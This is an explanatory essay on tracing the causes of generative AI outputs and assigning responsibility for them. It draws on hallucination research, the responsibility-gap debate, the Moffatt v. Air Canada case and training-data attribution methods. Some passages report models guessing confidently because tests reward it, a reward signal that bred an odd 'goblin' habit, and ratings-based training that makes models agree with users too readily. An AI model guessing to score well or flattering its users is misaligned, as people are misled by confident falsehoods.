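# Tracing and Explaining the Outputs of Generative AI, and Who Answers for Them

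## What it means to trace a model's output

In AI ethics, traceability means being able to find both what caused an output or harm and who is responsible for it. Ethicists have argued since the 2000s that systems that learn from data threaten traceability, because if no one can find out why such a system did something, it seems unfair to hold anyone responsible for the result. Generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request, has made this a practical question. People have sued AI companies over copied lyrics, false accusations and deaths, and judges must now decide how much anyone needs to know about a model's inner workings before someone is held responsible for its output.

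### A false dissertation title

On 9 May 2025 a user asked ChatGPT for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The model, GPT-4o, replied that the title was "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and that Kalai had completed the dissertation in 2002. The title was wrong, and so was the year, which was 2001. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) prints this reply beside those of two other companies' models, which gave other invented titles and placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005 and at MIT in 2007. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

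The sentence could have been caused by the documents in the training data, the later training in which people or automated graders rate a model's answers, the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model before the user writes anything), the wording of the user's question, or chance. Retrieval, in which a model fetches web pages or other documents while producing an answer, was not a cause here because none of the three models searched the web. The other factors could all have contributed, and they all act through the same mechanism.

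A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it turns input into output (one of the models that Kalai and colleagues tested has about 600 billion). Given the text so far, including the system prompt, the question and any of the answer already written, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again, until it picks a token that marks the end. At some point in the reply about Kalai, several years were presumably possible, with different probabilities, and the software picked 2002. No step in this loop checks a register of dissertations. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, gives this as the reason a fluent, confident answer can still be false.

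The software usually picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities. This is why DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although he was born in autumn. An operator can make the software always take the most probable token by setting the "temperature" to zero, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services still give varying answers at that setting. The main reason, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog (Willison (2025)), is server load. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many people are using the service. Batch size slightly alters the rounding in the arithmetic, which is sometimes enough to change which token is most probable. So a stranger's request, sent at the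 same moment, can be among the causes of a false sentence, although no one would blame the stranger for it.

It is natural to suspect the training data first, and to look for a document with the wrong title in it. There may be no such document. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a huge body of text, creates pressure towards falsehoods even if every sentence in that text is true. The proof compares producing statements with the easier job of sorting them. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors. Mix true statements from the training text half and half with random errors, and sort them by the model's own probabilities, accepting a statement if its probability is above $1/|E|$. If this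 sorting goes wrong at the rate $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{sort}}$, the rate at which the model generates errors obeys

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and their true share of the text. This first stage of training tends to make $\delta$ small. With birthdays $|V|/|E|$ is small too, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. And if a birthday never appears in the training data, no pattern marks it out from the other dates, sorting is close to coin-tossing, and the bound on errors is high. In a simplified setting the authors also show that the rate of hallucination should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text: if a fifth of birthdays appear once, expect errors on at least a fifth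 of birthdays. Capital cities, which appear over and over, rarely go wrong.

Training data attribution methods estimate which training documents contributed to a given output. If a model gets a dissertation title wrong, these methods might find documents that influenced how the model writes such titles, but none that contains the mistake.

The proof covers only the first stage of training. Later training can reduce such errors, but it can also introduce new causes. According to the life scientists' guide, training on people's ratings tends to make a model agree with its users too readily. Kalai and colleagues put more weight on how developers score models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher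 accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a detailed account of tracing a habit back to this later stage. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and it kept climbing in later models. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". Its system prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of the pattern. Staff then compared training answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that did not. They found that an automated reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers that mentioned the creatures higher in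 76.2 per cent of the datasets they audited. The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, and OpenAI found many examples of it in the text used to train GPT-5.5. The investigators did not need to decipher the weights, but they relied on usage statistics and training records that an outsider would not have had.

The user's question is the remaining candidate. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* divides false outputs into those that a vague or misleading prompt causes and those that come from the model itself. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that many errors do not fit either category alone. Hu and colleagues wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, added a fact that ruled out one of them, and asked models to choose. Across 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 per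 cent, depending on the model and its settings. In many failures, the model had correctly answered a separate question about the deciding fact, so missing knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers think that a strong association in the training text, such as Einstein with relativity, overrides the detail in the prompt that should have ruled him out. They infer this from the models' answers and did not observe the computation. If they are right, the error comes from the prompt and the weights together, and a different prompt or different weights would have avoided it.

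### Two questions in one word

The definition of traceability at the head of this section comes from Mittelstadt and colleagues' *The ethics of algorithms* (2016), which maps six ethical concerns about algorithms. Three are about evidence, which can be inconclusive (a correlation that does not justify the action taken on it), inscrutable (no one can see how the data led to the conclusion) or misguided (poor data, hence biased results). Two are about effects, which can be unfair outcomes or "transformative" changes to people's autonomy and privacy. The sixth is traceability. It is hard to detect harm from an algorithm, find its cause and assign blame for it, so both the cause and the responsibility need tracing. The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI* adopts this definition. So do Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues in *The Ethics of Algorithms*, a later review by the same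 Oxford group. They point out that traceability is the only one of the six that concerns both what people can know and what they ought to do.

We can trace who is responsible for an output even when we can't trace why the model produced it. No one can say why DeepSeek-V3 gave 15 June on one attempt and 1 January on another, but we know which company built the model and ran the app. Tsamados and colleagues report a proposal, based on principles of the Association for Computing Machinery, that an organisation should take responsibility for its algorithms however opaque they are. Someone might reject that rule as unfair, but it is workable because it can be applied without any knowledge of the model's weights.

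In a reverse case, reporters at ProPublica, an American news organisation, found that Facebook's advertising system let advertisers target a category called "Jew hater", which had more than 2,200 members. Facebook replied that algorithms had built the category from what users had entered about themselves, and that it had never intended or anticipated such a use. This explanation of the cause may well have been accurate, but it did not settle who should answer for the category. The philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham, quoted by Tsamados and colleagues, use the episode as their example of "agency laundering", which means distancing oneself from a suspect action by blaming the algorithm.

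Luciano Floridi, a co-author of both Oxford reviews, has proposed loosely reconnecting the two questions. Everyone in a network of people and machines who causally contributed to a bad outcome would by default bear full moral responsibility, whatever they intended, unless something overrides that default. The aim is to get mistakes corrected rather than to punish anyone. In the case of the false dissertation title, a great many people would be responsible by default, perhaps even the user who asked, so the result would depend almost entirely on the overriding conditions. But the proposal does address the responsibility gap, where someone seems to be owed an answer for a harm though no person meets the usual conditions for responsibility.

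### Why a cause stays hidden

Jenna Burrell's article *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) separates three sources of opacity in AI models, and they call for very different remedies. The first is secrecy, as when a company does not publish the rewards it used in training. A court order or a disclosure law can deal with that. The second is lack of expertise, where the code and documents are available but the person affected needs an expert witness to interpret them. The third is the complexity of the model itself. OpenAI's engineers have all of GPT-4o's weights but could not tell from them why the year came out as 2002. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain outputs by identifying the computations inside a model, is aimed at this third source.

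A company can hide how its system works by claiming that the system is too complex to explain. Tsamados and colleagues relay a warning that the real difficulty of explaining these systems should not become an incentive to build complicated ones to escape responsibility. They also note that developers can alter a deployed system continuously, which may make its history hard to trace. This could matter more than the unreadable weights to someone harmed by a chatbot, because the version that produced the harmful output may no longer be in service when a lawyer asks about it.

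Tsamados and colleagues distinguish explanations fitted to a particular person's interaction with a system from explanations of the model as a whole. The theorem about birthdays is of the second kind. It gives a reason to expect wrong dates at a certain rate, but doesn't explain why one of them was 15 June. The goblin investigation likewise explains a frequency. This may be enough for a regulator deciding whether a product is safe enough to sell, but a person harmed by one sentence will usually want to know about that sentence. A faithful explanation is one that matches the process that produced the output. If the person asks the chatbot, its reply may sound plausible without being faithful, because it comes out of the same token-by-token process.

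### What a court would ask

Suppose a scientist loses a job because of a false sentence like the one about Kalai, and she sues the chatbot's maker. The legal details vary by country and type of claim, but a few ideas recur.

To decide causation, courts usually start with the "but for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital*, an English case reported in 1969, a hospital doctor failed to examine a night watchman, who died of arsenic poisoning. The hospital had been careless, but it won because treatment would have come too late to save him. If the employer would have turned the scientist down anyway, her claim could fail for the same reason, however much she learned about the model.

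Whether she can link the company to the sentence depends a lot on which act she complains of. The sentence would not exist if the company had not decided to offer the chatbot, and showing that takes no knowledge of the weights. It may be impossible to tell whether the sentence would still have appeared without one particular reward used in training. The but-for test also counts far too many things as causes, including the user's question and possibly the stranger's request on the same server, so courts add further limits, such as whether the harm was a foreseeable result of the act.

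Many claims also require the claimant to prove fault, which can be intention, recklessness or negligence (the failure to take reasonable care). To show negligence, the scientist would probably have to point to something the company did or failed to do, such as ignoring complaints about false biographies, and internal records are valuable evidence of this. Strict liability does not depend on fault, so she would not have to prove it, but she would still have to prove harm, causation and, in a typical product claim, a defect.

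The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence doesn't settle a question. In a civil case it normally lies with the claimant, who must show that her version is more likely than not to be true. That rule favours the company if the relevant records are on its servers or if no one can interpret the model. A rebuttable presumption shifts the risk to the other side by treating a fact as proved unless that side disproves it. An English court did something similar in *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), where a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's premises onto a man walking along a Liverpool street, and the man could not show why it fell. The court held that barrels do not ordinarily fall out of buildings without negligence, and that the dealer had to prove otherwise.

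## Matthias's responsibility gap and its critics

The law of negligence presumes that somebody could have taken more care. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias, who worked at the computing centre of the University of Kassel in Germany, argued that once machines learn for themselves, there may be no such person. He wrote about lifts, Mars rovers and a robot dog, long before generative AI chatbots, but philosophers who discuss responsibility for AI still tend to start from his article.

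### The argument

Matthias says that we assign responsibility for ordinary machines according to who has control. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, we blame whoever made it. Sometimes we blame nobody, as when a technician on Earth steers a rover across Mars in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole. Society bears that loss, as it does with other accidents it covers through taxes and insurance.

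In another version of the case, the rover steers itself, using what it has learned from its own pictures of the ground, and again falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the decision rested on pictures the rover took after landing. Matthias thinks the same goes for a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at considerable cost. The manufacturer might prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but could not have predicted or prevented that particular wait. He also gives the example of a robot dog that discovers that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a child.

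Step by step, the argument is this:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knows the relevant facts and has control over what happens.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict or control its particular actions.
3. Nobody else can either.
4. So nobody is responsible for those actions.

Matthias supports the second premise with a short history of programming. A programmer who writes every instruction can inspect and correct each one. In an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored facts and rules, people can still read those facts and rules. In a neural network, what the system has learned is stored in weights that nobody can interpret directly, so the maker can only infer it from tests. If the machine also learns by trial and error while in use, errors are part of how it works, and old test results no longer reliably predict its behavior. Matthias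 concludes that we must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a gap that our usual ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. He means legal liability as well as moral responsibility, and mostly does not distinguish the two.

Chatbots fit only part of this description. Their weights are just as hard to read, but they do not normally change during a conversation, so a developer, unlike the maker of the learning lift, can test the same model that the public will use. Still, the developer cannot test every prompt that users will write, and the random choice of tokens adds further uncertainty. The second premise therefore holds for a single generated sentence, though for somewhat different reasons from the ones Matthias gave.

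### Judging the decision to release

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, disputes the premise that makers lack knowledge and control. Kroll accepts that people may be unable to follow a learning system's mechanism in detail. But people chose its purpose, measured its performance and decided it was good enough to release, and we can judge those decisions without inspecting its weights. An investigator can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected, and how they knew the system met its goals. If the company won't release its records, outsiders can still compare inputs with outcomes. ProPublica's reporters did this with COMPAS, a program that scores arrestees for American courts, and found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones.

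Kroll points out that doctors often cannot foresee what a treatment will do, yet we hold them to a standard of practice and punish those who fall below it. He calls using an inadequate system "malpractice" too, and says that anyone who describes its effects as unforeseeable is apologising for them in advance. He is equally strict about randomness. Engineers can make any system reproducible, so where reproducibility matters, he also counts its absence as malpractice. By that standard, the varying answers that Thinking Machines traced to server load are partly the operators' choice.

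Matthias anticipated a similar reply. In a footnote he allows that we might hold the lift's manufacturer responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but he calls this "a different point". The question is then whether blame for releasing a system is also blame for what the system does afterwards. In ordinary life it often is. For example, someone who lets a dog off the lead knowing that it bites is to blame for the bite, even though she could not have predicted whom it would bite or when.

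Matthias rejects this kind of statistical knowledge as a useful answer to the question of responsibility, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance does not rule out errors. This looks like the weakest point in his argument. A developer who has read Kalai and colleagues' theorem can expect a model to get a fifth of birthdays wrong without knowing which ones. But the developer knows enough to warn users, or to train the model to decline such questions, and negligence is largely about what people do with such knowledge.

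Kroll's argument is less convincing for general-purpose chatbots. An engineer can check whether a lung-cancer classifier is fit to classify lung cancer, but a chatbot offered for homework, legal questions and late-night conversation has no single purpose to test it against. Kroll would presumably answer that releasing a product with such a vague purpose is also a choice that can be judged. That is fair, but judging it requires a standard of care that his article does not supply.

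Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, criticize the other premise, that responsibility requires knowledge and control. They point out that people constantly act without full knowledge of what they are doing or full control over it. If that were enough to remove responsibility, we could make no sense of holding one another responsible. They draw on philosophers who justify blame partly by its effects on the person blamed, because being held to account trains people to become more responsible. On this view, we could have good reason to blame a developer whose control was incomplete, because developers who expect blame will take more control next time. Matthias, whose original concern was unfairness, could still object that a useful practice may be unfair to the person blamed.

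### One gap, several gaps or none

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that the argument ends in a gap, even if its premises are sound. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the reasoning as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm to a human being, that person is responsible and nothing is missing. If we cannot, and the machine is not something it makes sense to blame, then nobody is a proper target, and the demand for a culprit was a mistake. (Tigard also suggests, more controversially, that some kinds of responsibility might suit some machines.)

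This works well for the rover in the sandstorm, where few people would feel that anyone had escaped blame. It is less satisfying when a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, because a company exposed that person to the risk and made money by doing so. They may also want an explanation, a correction or compensation, as well as someone to blame.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) object in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that people throughout the debate use the word "responsible" for several different things. They separate four gaps. The first is a culpability gap, which exists if nobody deserves blame for a harm, and they say it is the only one Matthias dealt with. A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer explain their own conduct to one another, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient the grounds for a diagnosis that came from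 an AI system. Public accountability, the duty of officials to explain themselves to citizens, suffers when contractors write the software that decides who gets welfare benefits. The fourth gap is in what they call active responsibility, and it arises when engineers and managers do not see their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to meet it.

They also doubt that machine learning is the main cause of the responsibility gap. An accident with a partly automated car may involve a driver, a carmaker, two software firms, other drivers whose data trained the system, a standards body and a licensing agency, and each may have a decent excuse. Political theorists called this the "problem of many hands" long before anyone applied the term to neural networks.

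One might reply that we already live with such gaps. Bridges occasionally collapse although everyone involved took proper care, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a proposal by the philosophers Simpson and Müller to treat AI the same way, by keeping the risk as low as is technically feasible, sharing it fairly, and accepting that nobody will be to blame for some accidents. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but they think the proposal comes close to assuming what it needs to show, because nobody has settled what reasonable care means for AI the way engineers have for bridges.

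Danaher, a legal scholar, goes further and argues that some gaps are worth keeping. He disputes the assumption that it is always bad if nobody is responsible, which is not among the numbered steps but makes the conclusion alarming. He considers choices in which two moral demands conflict and neither outweighs the other, as when doctors had too few ventilators early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Whoever decides may suffer for it and be blamed by others, however well they chose. A machine could decide without suffering, but people benefit only if they don't trace the result back to whoever handed over the decision.

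The philosopher Di Nucci objects that handing over a decision never reduces one's responsibility. Hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget are as answerable for what goes wrong as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that delegating can be blameless even when the choice is tragic, as when two sides in a dispute go to an arbitrator and accept the ruling. He limits his argument to tragic choices and to systems that people have good grounds to trust. Most false outputs of generative AI do not involve tragic choices. Giving the correct title of a scientist's dissertation, for example, does not conflict with any other moral demand.

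Danaher also mentions a European Commission report that separates a compensation gap, where nobody pays for the harm, from gaps in culpability and accountability. The distinction matters to anyone harmed by a generated sentence, because Matthias's argument does not count equally against their claims to have someone blamed, to be given reasons and to be compensated.

### Blame and credit

The argument is most plausible when it is about blame. If a developer has tested a model well, warned its users and corrected known faults, and the model still produces a damaging sentence, perhaps nobody deserves blame for it. But that would be because the developer took care. The unpredictability of the sentence would not be enough on its own to rule out blame.

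In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues apply this point to people who use language models. They argue that recklessness or negligence is enough to earn blame for a bad result, whereas credit for a good one takes effort, talent or sacrifice. A student who gets an essay from ChatGPT in a minute has done little to deserve praise if it is good. If she posts it online unread and it spreads a falsehood, we blame her for doing so little. Generative AI therefore makes credit harder to earn but leaves blame about as easy to earn as before. Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect "achievement gaps", in which no human can take credit for a useful piece of work.

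Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), tested whether the public agrees. They asked 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore about a character called Robin, who publishes a blog post after only skimming it. In different versions, Robin wrote the post by hand, used a standard language model, or used one trained further on Robin's own writing. The post turned out to be either very useful or full of harmful disinformation, and participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved from 0 to 100. Using the standard model instead of writing by hand lowered Robin's credit by about 19 points in the UK, 25 in the United States and 12 in China. A programming error invalidated that comparison in Singapore. Blame did not fall significantly in any of the other three countries, and in the UK it rose by about 11 points.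 Using the personalised model restored most of the lost credit in the UK and the United States.

Participants gave Robin more blame than credit even when no AI was involved, so part of the asymmetry is unrelated to AI. Earp and colleagues also warn that ratings of credit and blame may not be comparable. The better evidence for an effect of AI is that credit fell when AI was involved but blame didn't. However, Robin is careless in the story and only skims, so the results don't show how people would judge a careful user. The researchers also did not ask about the company that made the model.

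Someone who publishes generated text has much more knowledge and control than Matthias's lift manufacturer. She could not predict what the model would write, but she could read it before posting it, and that is enough for blame even on Matthias's own terms. This reasoning does not apply to a chatbot that sends its answers straight to the public, because nobody at the company reads them first.

### Owing reasons

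A person who deserves no blame can still owe an explanation. Williams, Cloete and colleagues, in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (2022), call this duty "answerability" and find it at the core of the many competing definitions of accountability. Transparency only requires that information be available, while answerability also requires that someone can demand an account, and that we know who owes it, what it must cover and which standards apply. In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, Tigard treats such demands as one way we find out where responsibility lies. If so, we can ask for an explanation before we know who is responsible.

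Matthias is roughly half right about this duty. Nobody can explain the wrong year in GPT-4o's reply about Kalai. But a company's staff can explain why they released a model, what errors they expected, what they did about complaints and why they have not corrected a false statement. These are reasons for human decisions, and the opacity of a neural network does not excuse withholding them. An explanation generated by the chatbot would be a poor substitute, especially because, as Kroll points out, people tend to believe a machine's output.

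Jing (2026), in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, argues that the duty can lapse even if every fact in a generated text is correct. Jing imagines a historical report in which every citation is genuine and every page links to its source. But its main claim about causes repeats one earlier historian and does not address contrary evidence in the primary documents. Papers and institutions then cite the report as an established interpretation. Although it contains no hallucinations, there may be nobody who can give reasons for the judgment, answer objections to it or withdraw it. Jing wants such texts to stay open to revision, with the original materials accessible and a person or explicit structure that bears the consequences. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens.

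A fairly simple remedy is for somebody to adopt the text. A historian who signs the report can go back to the documents and defend the claim or retract it, and it hardly matters how the first draft was produced. Scientific journals already rely on something similar. Porsdam Mann and colleagues note that the standard criteria for authorship in medicine require an author to answer for the accuracy and integrity of the work, and that *Nature* and *Science* refuse to list language models as authors because a model cannot do so. Signing the report lets a person take on the duty to give reasons after the event, but it does not close a gap that consists in a lack of control, because nobody can acquire control over an output after it has been produced.

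### Compensation and the Air Canada chatbot

Matthias is least persuasive on compensation. He says that makers of learning machines cannot justly be liable for what they could not control, which would rule out strict liability. His own remark about insurance suggests otherwise, and Danaher proposes social insurance funds for unexpected harms from delegated decisions. Someone can owe compensation, or a fund can pay it, without a finding that any particular person deserves blame.

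A small dispute in Canada came close to putting Matthias's conclusion before an adjudicator. On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and the same day Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website. A chatbot on the site said that the airline offered reduced fares to bereaved relatives, and that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page stating that the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back, applied for the reduced fare within a week and spent months asking for a partial refund. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline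 still did not pay the refund.

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and neither side used a lawyer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss. Rivers found for Moffatt on all five and ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, 650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

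He did this without learning how the chatbot worked. Air Canada supplied no information about it, and Rivers said only that, in general, a chatbot is an automated system that responds to a user's prompts. It may not have been a generative model, since Moffatt used it 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If it followed a script, Matthias's problem did not arise. But Rivers's reasoning would apply to either kind, because he considered the chatbot part of the airline's website and saw no difference between information on a fixed page and information in a chatbot's reply. In the commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the lawyer Sookman (2024) calls the decision an incremental step from earlier law, which had dealt with people's liability for pre-programmed tools.

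Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It is not so far from Matthias, who wrote that we must attribute the errors of learning machines to the machines and not to their designers or operators. (A California statute now stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously.)

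So a claimant can win compensation with only half of what Mittelstadt and colleagues mean by traceability. Moffatt could show who was responsible for the website, what the chatbot had said and what it had cost, but never had to show why the chatbot said it. The facts were unusually convenient, though. Moffatt had a screenshot, was a customer of the only company involved, and had a loss that anyone could work out from the fares. The decision also carries little authority. Five days after it was issued, the legal scholar Steve Hedley described it as low-level and its analysis as rather superficial, in a mailing-list message headed *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*.

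That criticism applies above all to the finding of fault. Rivers found that the airline "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate", so he was not imposing strict liability, but he named no careless act, such as a skipped test or an ignored complaint. He reasoned that Air Canada had not explained why its web page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one against the other. Those are good reasons to think Moffatt was entitled to rely on the chatbot, but they are weak evidence of how much care the airline had taken. In practice Rivers inferred carelessness from the wrong answer and from Air Canada's failure to offer any defence of how it ran the chatbot, much as the court in *Byrne v Boadle* inferred it from a falling barrel.

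This barely addresses who was to blame. We don't know whether an employee wrote the wrong rule into the chatbot, a supplier sold the airline a poor product, or a model generated the rule. We also don't know whether anyone had noticed the problem before Moffatt did. If Air Canada had shown that its staff regularly tested the chatbot against its fare rules, Rivers would have had to decide whether that was enough, which would probably have required knowing how the chatbot worked.

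## Searching the training data for the source of an answer

Air Canada never explained where its chatbot's rule about refunds came from. If a language model had generated the rule, an engineer could have looked for its source in the model's training data. Researchers have two main methods for this. Text matching finds passages that appear both in the answer and in the training data. It is fast and exact, but the documents it finds may have had no effect on the answer. An influence function estimates how the answer would have changed if the developer had left a particular document out. That is close to the "but for" question a court would ask, but the estimates for language models are often poor.

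### Matching words in trillions of tokens

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes its OLMo language models together with all the text it trained them on. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches this text for pieces of an answer and shows the user every document it finds. For the largest OLMo model at the time, the text contained 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. In a test on 98 conversations, where answers averaged 458 tokens, the search took 4.46 seconds per answer.

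Reading through trillions of tokens would take too long, so the developers sort the text in advance. They treat the text from each position in the training data onwards as one long string, then put all these strings in order. Programmers call the result a suffix array. To find the longest match for some words in an answer, the software looks up where those words would fall in the sorted list. If the exact words aren't there, one of the two neighbouring entries shares the longest possible opening with them, much as a misspelt word in a dictionary would fall beside words that begin the same way. Each step of the lookup halves the list, so searching a trillion entries takes only about 40 steps. The software runs these lookups from every token in the answer at once.

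The whole process has five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data, stays within one sentence and is not part of a longer match.
2. Multiply together the overall frequencies of the tokens in each stretch, and keep the stretches with the lowest results, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. This favours long and unusual wording.
3. Fetch up to ten passages from the training data that contain each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
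4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge passages from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and the answer.

When OLMo wrote that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool found documents with the same words, and the user could follow a link to the original web page and judge whether to trust it. When OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool matched the sentence "I'm going on an adventure" to fan fiction about hobbits. But the line is famous from the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*, and the fan presumably took it from there. OLMo could have learned it from any document that quotes the film.

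So a match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model got them from the document displayed. Short or common phrases may not come from any particular document, since a model that has learned English will produce them anyway. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it.

Text matching can also miss the real source, because a small change in wording breaks the match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed identifiers (the names of variables and functions). OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed identifier. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it did much worse than a rival tool, because each new name split the match into short pieces that many programs share.

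The search also requires the complete training data. Any developer could offer the search for its own models, but the companies behind the leading chatbots do not publish their training data. So only OpenAI could search for the source of GPT-4o's false title for Adam Kalai's dissertation. An outsider can give a model the beginning of a text and see whether it supplies the rest, but this works only if the model has memorised the text, meaning that it stores the text in a form it can reproduce. Memorisation in this sense was the issue in *GEMA v OpenAI* and *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

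### Estimating the effect of one document

The direct way to find out what a document did is to train the model again without it. That would cost far too much to do for each document, so researchers borrowed the influence function from statistics, where it dates from the 1970s. It estimates the result of retraining from the finished model. For a model trained on $N$ documents, the estimated effect of removing document $z$ is

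$$f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta^{\star}) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\theta^{\star})^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z,\theta^{\star})$$

$\theta^{\star}$ stands for the weights after training, and $\theta_{-z}$ for the weights the model would have had without the document $z$. The number $f$ represents the output to be explained, for example as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a false title. The loss $\mathcal{L}(z,\theta^{\star})$ measures how badly the model predicts the document. Its gradient, $\nabla \mathcal{L}$, gives the rate at which the loss would change with each weight, and so shows which way the document pulled the weights during training. The Hessian, $H$, measures how sharply the average loss over all the documents curves around the final weights. Multiplying by its inverse turns the pull into a movement, which is larger where the rest of the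 data constrain the weights less. $\nabla f$ then turns this movement into a change in the output, and $1/N$ is the share of a single document in the training.

Suppose a model has a single weight, $\theta$, which is also its output, and its training data are the numbers 2, 4 and 9. If the loss on each number $z$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$, training sets $\theta$ to their mean, which is 5. The gradient of the loss on 9 is $5 - 9 = -4$, and the Hessian and $\nabla f$ are both 1. The estimated change in the output from removing the 9 is therefore $-4$ divided by the number of training examples, which is $-4/3$, or about $-1.33$. The actual change is $-2$, because the mean of 2 and 4 is 3.

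The estimate is too small because the formula calculates the effect of slightly reducing the 9's weight, then extends that effect in a straight line until the weight is zero. But as the 9 loses weight, the other numbers make up a larger share of the total weight, and the mean moves faster. For a mean, the true change is $N/(N-1)$ times the estimate, which makes it 50% larger for three numbers but only about 0.1% larger for a thousand. With billions of documents, this error would hardly matter for any single document.

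The serious errors arise partly because researchers have to approximate the Hessian. It has an entry for every pair of weights, which comes to more than $10^{21}$ entries for a model with 52 billion weights. The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss and that only one set of weights achieves it, and neither is true of a large language model.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, largely solved the problem of size. Working mostly at Anthropic, they used a method called EK-FAC to approximate the Hessian one layer at a time, and applied influence functions to models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. The largest model previously studied this way had 300 million.

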